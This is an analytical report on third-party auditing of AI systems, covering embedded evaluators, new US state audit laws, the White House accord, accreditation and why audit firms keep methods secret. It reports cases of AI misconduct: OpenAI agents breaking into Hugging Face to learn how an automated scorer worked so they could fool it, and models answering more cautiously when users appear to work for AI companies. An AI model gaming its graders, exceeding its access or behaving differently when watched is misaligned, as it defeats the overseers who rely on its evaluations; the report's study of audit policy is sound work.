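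The main argument for embedding evaluators is that they can see how a company makes decisions. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training, talk to employees and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He said that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

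The Hugging Face case supports this argument. The outside researchers arrived ten days after OpenAI noticed the problem and needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. Evaluators already at OpenAI would have known which records existed and whom to ask. They might also have seen the 27 June alert, but OpenAI's own staff saw it and let the test continue. Embedded evaluators would have needed the independence to disagree with staff and a way to get their objections acted on.

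Critics doubt that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Chiodo expects them to make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators who adopt a company's outlook may stop questioning its assumptions, even if nobody pressures them.

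Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that Accenture was setting up a business group around its Claude models and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on them. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, so a damaging finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Other evaluators could do the work without this conflict, but few are as large. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would take the choice of evaluator away from the company being evaluated, though it would not remove the social pressure on evaluators who work there every day.

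An embedded evaluator who tests a model through an employee's account might also see better behaviour than the public gets. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that it has become harder to detect because the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

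Goyal and colleagues describe a range of options, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access. If both were used, the outside auditors could test released models and compare the results with the embedded team's earlier reports, which would give that team a reason to be careful.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Embedding evaluators will do little for outsiders unless the evaluators can report what they find. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than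 technical.

Chiodo's position is too strict, because a report that revealed an unfixed security weakness could do real damage. Withholding information because it is proprietary is harder to defend, because almost everything about an unreleased model is proprietary, including the facts that would explain why it misbehaved. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it withheld context about the training of the model that led the attack. The company may have had a good commercial reason, but readers cannot check.

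By October the evaluators' independence was in question. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Reuters report from 13 October about a fight over what independent reviewers could make public. Two days later, in an update on its plans, Anthropic promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks". Kalkar and colleagues call this vague because it leaves open who decides how much access is enough.

OpenAI has proposed a separate system for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Curi notes that this system is voluntary. Henry Papadatos, director of the non-profit SaferAI and one of Brundage's co-authors, told her that the companies' efforts were good but relying on their goodwill was not enough.

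Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require companies to share the information an evaluation needs, and to have an arbitrator rule on disagreements about access. The evaluator could also report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

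## New laws and accreditation rules for AI auditors

Four American states passed laws on outside AI auditors in 2026, and six large AI companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. The rules differ on who may audit, what makes an auditor independent, and who can see the auditor's method.

| Rule | Who may audit | What independence requires | Who sees the method |
|---|---|---|---|
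| California SB 813 | Any auditor, with or without the state's designation | No control by the auditee, and no fee tied to the result | State agency in full, legislature in summary |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | No conflicting interests, and no auditing of one's own work | Auditee sees the basis of the results, public sees a redacted outline |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five bodies chosen by the state | No definition in Kalkar and colleagues' summary | No disclosure rule in their summary |
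| Illinois SB 315 | "Competent" auditors, with no licensing body named | "Financially independent" of frontier companies | Publication rules cover the audit results |
| White House accord | Any external auditor or evaluator | Undefined | Company's board committee gets the auditor's reports |

### California's designation and registry

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on the same day in September, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates an official status, independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. Auditors don't have to apply for the status, and developers don't have to hire an IVO.

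Kalkar and colleagues write that designation requires "expertise, independence, and documented methods". The operative sections of the law don't use that last phrase, but they do require each applicant to file the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. The agency must also consider poor documentation when it decides whether to suspend an IVO. The law doesn't mention thresholds or grading rules, though the agency could ask for them when it writes the application form.

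The company under assessment may pay the independent verification organization (IVO) "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee does not depend on the result, and may hire a different IVO next time. Polluting plants in Gujarat got lenient audits under a similar arrangement, apparently without tying the fee to the result.

The final law gives audits much less legal weight than the early drafts did. The first AI version of the bill gave developers a defence against injury claims if an approved body had certified their system. A later version presumed that developers with certified systems had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the enacted text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Stronger legal protection would have given developers more reason to seek a lenient certifier. The final law reduces that incentive, but it also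 gives them less reason to buy an audit.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The term covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary audit like ORCAA's audit of HireVue would seem to fall outside it.

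Both California laws use this definition. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined an audit as a check of whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final wording, an auditor could complete a covered audit by examining a company's procedures, without testing the model.

To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a list of the laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The law then requires it to assign competent people and follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but no official checks this in advance.

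The independence rules are more specific. An auditor may not audit a control it materially designed, or take the job if it has an interest likely to impair its objectivity. Anyone who had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors may not look for a job at the client during the audit, but they may start negotiating for one as soon as it ends. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

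Under the law, auditors are also expected to suggest fixes for the problems they find, where appropriate. If a client adopts a suggestion, the same auditor may be judging its own idea a year later. Whether that counts as auditing its own work depends on how much of the fix it designed. Kalkar and colleagues propose a clearer rule that would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

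Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the state's accountancy board, which investigates.

For other auditors, the agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, but AB 1405 sets up no routine inspections. Few people will be in a position to report misconduct. The client sees the audit report but has no reason to complain if the audit was lenient, and the public doesn't see the report. The auditor's own employees are best placed to come forward, and the law protects them from retaliation. New York City also relied on complaints and received very few.

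### Whether filed methods become public

SB 813 requires the agency to publish its own requirements and criteria, but does not require it to publish the methods that applicants file. The law does not mention requests under California's public records rules, so it is unclear how much an outsider could obtain that way.

Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly report with "summaries" of its standards and methodologies. It can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for five years and, in any published version, describe what kind of information it removed and why. Under SB 813, the IVO would vouch for its own redactions, whereas in the Hugging Face investigation outside researchers vouched for the redactions of the company they were investigating.

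AB 1405 requires the agency to post each auditor's registration information online, including its standard operating procedure. That document only has to include references to any standards the auditor applies and the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. An auditor that makes such claims can redact trade secrets, and one that makes none could probably comply by naming a few public standards, without revealing any of its tests or thresholds.

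The client gets much more information, in a report that must include the results, the documentation needed to show their basis, and any gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must keep this material for ten years, so an investigator could examine it later. AB 1405 does not require the auditor or the client to publish it.

California will give the public the names of auditors, a rough idea of the standards they use and, eventually, the state's criteria for a good auditor, but this won't be enough for an outsider to repeat an audit.

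### Illinois, Connecticut and pending bills

Illinois is the only one of the four states that requires AI companies to undergo audits. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must have a yearly independent audit from 2028, a year before California's registry opens. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law calls for auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but it names no body to license them. "Financially independent" will need interpretation, because an auditor may own no shares in a developer but still depend on it for half its income.

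The law sets requirements for publishing audit results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, offered input on the bill's wording. Readers will learn more from the published results than from California's registry, but they may not learn how the auditor reached those results, which many of the EU's platform audits don't disclose.

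Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five expert-led bodies to assess AI systems against state standards. Companies that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits, which gives them a reason to volunteer. They also have a reason to prefer the most lenient body, unless the state's standards are precise enough to prevent that.

Virginia has only commissioned a study, which could lead to a licensing bill in early 2027. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would offer auditors a voluntary licence if they are independent of the AI industry and their methods are rigorous enough for the risks they assess. The state could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. California's laws lack this useful condition.

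At the federal level, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce to assess very large developers every six months. Members of Congress introduced it in July 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues listed it as not yet passed in October. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This might attract more auditors to risky work, but careless auditors would also have less to lose.

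### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control in the two-page document:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
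2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

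The companies set dates for their pledges at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

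The deadlines are in an odd order, because a company can meet the first by signing a contract with an auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls to be audited. Starting early could help if the auditor helps make the standards testable, but it would then later judge controls it had helped to shape. Companies also have only four weeks to choose an auditor and negotiate access, so some may turn to firms they already work with, such as the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September.

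The accord calls for an independent auditor without defining independence. Desai (2026) points out in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* that it also does not define who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks, and still announce a favourable independent assessment.

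Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain business from rules that favoured accredited auditors. Her criticism is still sound, because anyone can check a two-page document for a definition, and HireVue's publicity showed how a company can present a narrow audit as a broad one. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial relationships, transparent methods and independent review of the auditors' work. She also warns that the process must not become too expensive for smaller developers.

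Another commercial auditor made a similar plea in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Such undercutting apparently happened in Gujarat.

### Accreditation instead of publication

Accreditation is a way to check auditors without making their methods public. The auditor shows its procedures, and perhaps its files, to an oversight body, whose experts see far more than a published report would contain. If the body is satisfied, it grants the auditor a status that clients and the public can look up.

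The public then has to trust the oversight body, but cannot tell from an auditor's accreditation what that body examined. It may have reviewed only the auditor's staff and conflict-of-interest policy, or it may also have studied the tests and reopened finished audits.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the main international standard in this area, applies to organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to run its AI. The standard leaves out the evidence behind a particular audit. It is also several steps away from the AI itself, because the accreditor examines the certifier, the certifier examines the company's procedures, and the company tests its own model. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that the company is organised but weak evidence that its model is safe.

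Kalkar and colleagues find that neither the criteria nor the institutions yet exist to accredit people who evaluate AI systems directly. They want each approval to cover defined kinds of work, so that a body approved to assess AI classroom tutors would not automatically be approved to assess a model's hacking abilities.

AIUC-1 certification for AI agents comes closer to testing the product. Desai reports that AIUC, the company behind it, and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now jointly offer it with a SOC 2 examination. SOC 2 is a common accountant's report on how well a company's controls protect its customers' data. The joint offering includes quarterly technical tests of agents. Retesting is an improvement on a yearly certificate because a developer may change an agent many times between audits.

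The AICPA also writes the professional standards that AB 1405 accepts from accountants in place of California's own independence rules. It therefore sets rules for AI audits while helping to sell them. Its rules long predate this product, so there is no sign that it wrote them to help sales, but the state will depend heavily on one organisation's judgement.

In financial auditing, the PCAOB inspects parts of audits that firms have already completed, which goes further than accrediting firms at the point of entry. Kalkar and colleagues propose the same for IVOs. An oversight body would examine some evaluations chosen at random, some with especially high stakes, and some that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections, or call it materially deficient. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own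 expense.

Random inspection raises the chance that somebody competent will notice an easy test, even if the public never sees it. AB 1405 doesn't provide for random inspections, although it makes auditors keep the records an inspector would need. An oversight body could also publish the results of its inspections and keep the methods private. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar practice in the drug industry, where the US Food and Drug Administration regularly inspects manufacturers and publishes the results.

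### The case for a standards board

Manheim and colleagues argue that AI auditing needs a permanent board to write and revise standards for how to conduct an audit, which are different from standards for what an AI system must do.

The paper's main argument is that fixed standards go out of date too quickly. Within about a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to read images and a built-in image generator. An audit standard written for the original product would not have covered these additions. Risks can also grow when the model stays the same. Auditors had assumed that models that only produce text could not carry out projects with many steps, until programs such as AutoGPT did so in early 2023 by linking several copies of a model. A fixed test can also lose its value once the developer has seen it. The paper's example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI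 had access to its questions and many of the answers.

They see problems with the obvious alternatives to a board. Standards written by the industry lack credibility, and government rules are often poorly adapted and hard to change. A board could keep consulting developers, auditors, officials and the public. It could also have auditors examine more than the finished model, which may show no visible trace of deliberate tampering with its training data. Aviation auditors even ask employees how safe they think their company's culture is.

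Manheim and colleagues propose that AI auditors, like financial auditors, see a company's internal information without the company having to publish it. They want the audit standards to be public and widely adopted, so their proposal protects the developer's secrets more than the auditor's. An audit firm under such a board could keep some test questions private, but the procedure it was supposed to follow would be public.

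The board has weaknesses too. Constant revision makes it harder to compare this year's audits with last year's. The industry could also gain control of the board, a danger the paper recognises from drug regulation. That risk seems high in a field as small as AI evaluation.

A draft of California's SB 813 would have set up a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission by July 2027 to develop standards for AI auditors to use. The final law instead gives an existing agency, rather than a specialist body, the narrower task of setting criteria for IVOs. The agency must review these criteria regularly and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

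### Whether the tests work

Accreditors and inspectors mostly check whether an auditor followed its method properly. Kalkar and colleagues object that these checks do not show whether the method can support the auditor's conclusion.

In the GPT-4 example that Eticas used, the model leaked email addresses only after researchers had shown it examples of disclosure. An accredited auditor could test only requests without those examples, record every step and report a low risk, and an inspector who checked the file against the auditor's written procedure would find nothing wrong.

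This is a problem throughout the field. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. California's laws do little to address this. SB 813 tells the agency to consider whether an IVO identifies the metrics and methodologies behind its assessments, but not whether anyone has shown that these work.

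Other fields check that their testing methods work. American drug regulators expect data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose. Nuclear regulators compare the predictions of computer models of reactors with experimental results. Kalkar and colleagues want something similar for AI, with oversight bodies requiring validated methods as they become available. Until then, an IVO should say so when it is asked a question that no reliable method can answer.

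They also suggest borrowing proficiency tests from forensic laboratories, where analysts may receive a planted case without knowing it. An oversight body could, for example, give several AI auditors a model with a known flaw and see which ones find it. This would test the auditor and its method together without requiring the auditor to publish anything. It would be less useful for dangers that nobody knows how to plant, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being tested.

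An inspector can confirm in private that an auditor did what it promised, but validating the auditor's methods is harder to combine with secrecy. If only the auditor and one oversight body have seen a test, few people have had the chance to discover that it measures the wrong thing. Kalkar and colleagues want research institutions to publish protocols and share test materials so that others can repeat the studies and find mistakes.

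## Why audit firms keep their methods secret

Audit firms rarely explain in public why they keep their methods private. Eticas is an exception, and several auditors in the 2022 survey cited client confidentiality. Most of the other arguments for secrecy come from researchers and government bodies writing about how evaluators should behave, so they offer possible justifications but don't establish a particular firm's motives. The arguments also apply to different parts of a method, so a good reason to hide test questions may not justify hiding the pass mark.

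### Recovering the cost of a method

The commercial argument for secrecy is that a good method is expensive to develop, cheap to copy and hard to protect once it is public. Suppose a firm spends $500,000 developing tests and thresholds for chatbots and expects to sell 50 audits. It has to add $10,000 to the price of each audit to recover the money. A rival that copies the published method can charge $10,000 less and take the work, so a firm that expects to be copied may never develop the method.

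Copyright and patents give audit firms little protection for their methods. Copyright protects the text of a manual but not the procedure it describes, as the US Supreme Court decided in 1879 in Baker v. Selden, a case about a bookkeeping system. To get a patent, a firm has to publish the procedure, and since 2014 American courts have made patents on business methods hard to get.

Trade-secret law is a better fit for audit firms. In both the United States and the European Union, it protects information that is commercially valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A firm can sue an employee who takes its test scripts to a competitor, but not a competitor that works out a similar test independently. If the firm publishes a method, it permanently loses trade-secret protection for it.

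Eticas gives a commercial reason for leaving part of its method unpublished, which is that it sees the value of its accumulated practice in that part. Galdon Clavell and colleagues add that showing the calibration of many risks "would expose the practitioner layer without strengthening the argument". The firm also takes the kind of precautions trade-secret law expects. For an earlier version of its risk list, it put the internal files behind a login and deliberately omitted a licence statement, warning readers not to assume they could reuse them.

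The argument is strongest for tests, because scripts, test data and software take the most effort to produce. It also applies to some extent to thresholds. A threshold that a firm has derived from dozens of past audits may have taken a lot of work, and a rival can copy it by reading one number. But Eticas calls its own thresholds a first attempt. The other layers are easy to produce or already public. Lists of AI risks are plentiful, many metrics are standard, and a grading rule such as "the worst result sets the grade" fits in a sentence.

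Secrecy can also stop a firm from earning its money back. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers of information don't know what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. An audit client has a similar problem, even though it is buying the audit and not the method behind it. If one firm runs a thousand careful tests, another runs ten easy ones, and both sell a "privacy assessment" without showing how it works, the client has no reason to pay more for the first. The careful firm then can't recover the $500,000 it spent.

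Firms can offer to show the method to a serious buyer under a nondisclosure agreement, or they can publish a sample, as Eticas did. A sample is good evidence that the firm can produce one proper test, but its unpublished tests may be less developed. A private viewing helps only the buyer, and a buyer that wants a lenient audit can use it to find one.

Publishing methods does not appear to have put any audit firm out of business. BABL AI published its criteria for New York City's bias audits in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* and was still doing such audits in 2025. But the city had already published the formula used in these audits, so BABL AI revealed less than a firm would by publishing tests of its own.

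### Keeping companies from tuning to the test

A company that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them without fixing the underlying problem. It can do so by accident, because developers gather training data from the internet, where published tests end up. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), calls this contamination a well-established problem and advises evaluators to hold back part of each test set. They may have to hold back a large part, because a developer can use the released questions to generate similar ones and train on those.

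Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest that auditors add "canary" data, distinctive material that auditors can later use to check whether a model was trained on the test.

All this supports hiding the test items (the particular questions, prompts or records), but not necessarily the criteria. In school exams, for example, the questions are secret until the day, but pupils know the syllabus and how many marks each question carries.

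In July 2026 the American standards agency, NIST, launched a similar programme for AI (NIST, 2026). It tests models in its own closed environment, on data that their developers have not seen. It will publish the task, the metric, the scores and their uncertainty for each eligible model. NIST's *AITE FAQ* says each task will also have a document specifying the evaluation. The programme started with only three tests and results from a single model. It compares models without passing or failing them, so it is a precedent for publishing metrics but not for publishing thresholds.

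An auditor can publish a test's pass threshold without spoiling the test if it keeps the prompts secret. For example, an auditor might announce that it will make 1,000 attempts to extract customer records from a chatbot, and that the chatbot fails if more than 0.1% succeed. A developer that has seen the prompts can block those 1,000 and score 0%, even if the chatbot leaks records in 5% of other attempts. If the auditor writes new prompts of the same kind, the same chatbot will leak about 50 times and fail. A developer that knows only the threshold knows how far it has to reduce leaks, but still has to reduce them to pass.

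Companies can still exploit chance. A chatbot that leaks in 0.2% of attempts, twice the limit, has about a 41% chance of passing one such test. If the company can take three tests and report only the best, its chance of passing rises to 79%. Requiring auditors to report every test would prevent this, but keeping the threshold secret wouldn't, because the company only needs to know whether it passed.

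Defenders of secret criteria can appeal to Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, people optimise for it and neglect what it was meant to capture. Brundage and colleagues cite this danger and want audit criteria protected against gaming. For example, a company can adjust its hiring software until the results for men, women and each racial group pass the four-fifths rule, while the software still disadvantages Black women. But the fault in that case is that the metric doesn't cover combinations of race and sex. Hiding the metric would make this fault harder for outsiders to notice, and the company might well learn the metric anyway. When a metric does capture the harm, companies should tune their software to it.

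An auditor that still worries about tuning could publish the threshold after the audit. English examination boards set grade boundaries after marking, to allow for how hard the paper was, and then publish them. An AI auditor, however, would need to fix its threshold before seeing the client's result, perhaps by filing it with an oversight body. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar practice, pre-registration, in which the auditor records its questions, metrics and criteria for success in advance.

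Checks against cheating are part of how an auditor calculates the metric, but it makes sense to keep them secret along with the questions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They might have learned this from a public description of what the scorer checked.

This argument explains the behavior of commercial audit firms poorly, because an auditor trying to prevent tuning would hide its tests from the client above all, and these firms usually tell the client more than they tell the public. ORCAA discussed its completed Ethical Matrix with HireVue but did not publish it, and California's AB 1405 requires auditors to give clients the basis of their results. Even hiding the tests from the client may not be enough, because a developer that runs its own model can see the auditor's prompts as they arrive,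 unless it promises not to look.

The argument for secrecy is therefore strong for an evaluator that tests frontier models with a private question set, but weak for most audits of hiring software, where the auditor calculates selection rates from past records and has no questions to leak.

### Client confidentiality

Auditors see source code, personal data and unfixed security weaknesses that a client has good reason to keep private. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) points out that an auditor can still release such information in anonymous or aggregated form. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes contracts that bind auditors to confidentiality, with terms tailored to the client. It also argues that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies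 regularly recruit from one another.

These are good reasons to protect a client's data and some of the findings. They seldom justify keeping the method secret, because most of it should exist before the client signs the contract. For example, an auditor can publish that it fails any chatbot that leaks data in more than 0.1% of attempts without revealing anything about a particular bank's chatbot.

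Established audit professions distinguish between disclosing their methods and disclosing client information. The international standard for bodies that certify management systems requires them to publish information about their audit processes without being asked, according to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016). A general description may satisfy that rule, so it does not force certifiers to publish their tests or thresholds. But they can evidently describe how they work without breaching client confidentiality.

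Accountants have a stricter rule, which according to ICAEW requires that everyone to whom an assurance report is addressed have access to the criteria behind it. The criteria may be in a private contract, but that limits who can receive the report. If AI auditors followed this rule, they could not address a verdict to the public while showing the criteria only to the client.

Some audited companies also favour disclosure, at least in principle. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose. The list omits pass marks but includes the system tested, the tools it could use, the software that ran the test, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results.

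Still, describing a method can reveal details about a client if the auditor built the test around that client's system. For example, OpenAI redacted one of the investigators' methods from the Hugging Face report. Thresholds may also belong to the client, as they did in ORCAA's report on HireVue, although HireVue let ORCAA publish them. An auditor can redact passages like these and publish the rest.

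Some survey respondents gave client confidentiality as their reason for not sharing a link to their audit process. Confidentiality would be a good reason to withhold a client's results, but it does not explain why a firm has no general description of its process to share. Some of these firms may never have written such a description.

### Legal liability

A client might sue an auditor over a bad verdict, for example if an honest report made the client's share price fall, and someone harmed by a system might sue the auditor that passed it. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors typically have much less money than AI developers or insurers, so one lawsuit could cost an auditor far more than its fee. They worry that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny is most useful.

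They use this to argue for legal protection, not for secrecy. It supports secrecy only if published details help the people who sue, which is plausible. A published list of tests shows which ones the auditor skipped, and a published threshold or grading rule makes it easy to prove that the auditor departed from it. This motive for secrecy could therefore apply to every layer.

There is little evidence that liability makes firms hide their methods. They do, however, publicly limit what they promise. EY stated that it gave no assurance on the design of YouTube's algorithms, and BABL AI stated that it had not certified the pymetrics games as "bias-free". These disclaimers may protect the firms better than secrecy would.

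Secrecy does little to protect an auditor once a case has begun, because a court can order it to hand over its working papers. An auditor that followed a published and widely accepted procedure may also find its work easier to defend than one that followed a private procedure. The public can sue only in limited circumstances anyway. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants were not liable for mere negligence to a lender who had relied on accounts they certified for a client. American states have since taken different approaches, and some allow more claims of this kind.

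Secrecy can, however, prevent a case from starting. A rejected job applicant who can't see how an auditor tested the software is unlikely to discover that the test was poor. This benefits the auditor only by keeping people with good claims from learning that they have them, so it is hard to defend publicly as a reason for secrecy.

Legal protection would address the fear more directly. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours" for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, with someone still liable for harm within the scope of the audit. Lawmakers could also require auditors to publish their criteria to qualify.

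### Dangerous test material

Some tests contain information that could be used to hurt people. An evaluator checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon may need detailed questions about weapons and an answer key. ISED says such datasets cannot safely be made public, and that publishing successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) would give attackers step-by-step instructions.

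This is the best argument for secrecy, because the harm could be severe and nobody can take back a published answer key. It applies mainly to the test items. ISED extends it to any part of the metric or procedure that would help an attacker, which seems right. For instance, a marking guide for questions about a pathogen has to include the correct answers. But an attacker gains very little from learning a threshold, such as that a model fails if more than 2% of its answers meet the marking guide.

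Outsiders cannot easily check whether withheld material is really dangerous, so a firm could withhold anything embarrassing by calling it dangerous. ISED's guidance offers partial remedies. Evaluators can explain how they created and checked a dataset, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps publish harmless made-up examples. They can also vary the detail by reader. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments may see more sensitive material, and the developer may need the exact vulnerabilities to fix them.

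Few commercial audits need this exception. For example, neither the four-fifths rule nor an audit of whether hiring software treats men and women alike contains anything that would help a terrorist.

### Improvised methods

Some firms may publish no method because they devise a new one for each client. They have little reason to disclose this, since a "proprietary methodology" sounds better to potential clients.

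There is good evidence that improvisation is common. This is consistent with the home-made frameworks in the 2022 survey and the unwritten criteria that Brundage and colleagues found among evaluators of frontier models. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts AI auditing with auditing in finance, health care and software, which has established tools, metrics and processes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work in the field, write of "skilled practitioners applying ad hoc frameworks". Even Eticas, in its current list, has tests for only two of the four ways it says sensitive information can leak.

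The idea that any particular firm stays silent about its methods because it improvises is only an inference. California may provide some evidence, because applicants under SB 813 will have to file a method, which will be awkward for those that have none.

Auditors can have good reasons to improvise. Brundage and colleagues consider loosely structured attempts to break a model essential, because they can uncover weaknesses that a fixed procedure would miss. An auditor should also be able to follow up unexpected findings. Improvisation explains why a firm can't publish its method in advance, but not why it would keep the method secret afterwards. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach adapted their method as they went and still published most of it afterwards, which any auditor that keeps notes could also do.

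### Negotiable scope

Vagueness can also make an audit easier to sell. Suppose a firm publishes a standard privacy audit with four tests. If a client pays for only one, anyone can see that the audit is incomplete. If the firm promises only a "privacy assessment", the two can agree on one test and the client can still advertise the result without either of them lying. The client saves money and avoids three chances to fail, and the auditor keeps a customer that might otherwise have gone to a cheaper firm.

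Auditors and clients negotiate scope. HireVue chose the use case that ORCAA examined, and OpenAI and its investigators agreed on seven questions. Such choices can decide the outcome. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that auditors could construct test data for New York's bias audits in several ways, which might produce very different results. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company keep a commitment in form but not in substance, and that overly flexible standards encourage companies to shop around for a favourable opinion.

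The idea that firms keep their methods vague in order to negotiate is an inference from incentives, mainly the auditor's wish to be hired again. None of this shows that a firm has done so. Even an auditor with no such motive would have to discuss with the client what to examine, because AI systems differ and budgets are limited.

A firm's report can help distinguish the two explanations, because an auditor that profits from vagueness would prefer not to draw attention to what it left out. ORCAA plainly stated the limits of its HireVue audit, which is evidence against this motive in its case. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, which would leave less room for bargaining whatever the motive.

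### Which layers the reasons cover

The table rates how well each reason justifies hiding each layer from the public. Only the test has a strong reason for secrecy, and that reason applies mainly to its items. None of the reasons is a good one for hiding the risk vocabulary or the grading rule, and the case for hiding metrics and thresholds depends on special circumstances.

| Reason | Risk vocabulary | Test | Metric | Threshold | Grading rule |
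|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering development costs | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial, if costly to derive | Weak |
| Preventing tuning to the test | None | Strong for items, weak for the general procedure | Partial, for checks against cheating | Weak, and only until the audit is over | Weak |
| Client confidentiality | None | Partial, if it reveals the client's system | Weak | Partial, if the client set it | None |
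| Legal liability | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Dangerous material | None | Strong, but for few audits | Partial, for marking guides | None | None |
| Improvised method | None | Only until the audit is over | Only until the audit is over | Only until the audit is over | Only until the audit is over |
| Negotiable scope | None | None | None | None | None |

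## What outsiders can and cannot check

A firm with a good reason to hide its test questions can still publish enough for outsiders to check some of its work. How much information outsiders need depends on whether they want to compare the audit with another, repeat it, or contest its conclusion.

### Comparing, repeating and contesting an audit

A reader comparing two audits must tell whether different verdicts come from different systems or different methods. The reader needs each audit's risk vocabulary, metric and measured results, and a general description of its tests. To compare the verdicts, the reader also needs both firms' thresholds and grading rules. The test questions can stay secret if each firm describes its tests well enough to show whose were harder.

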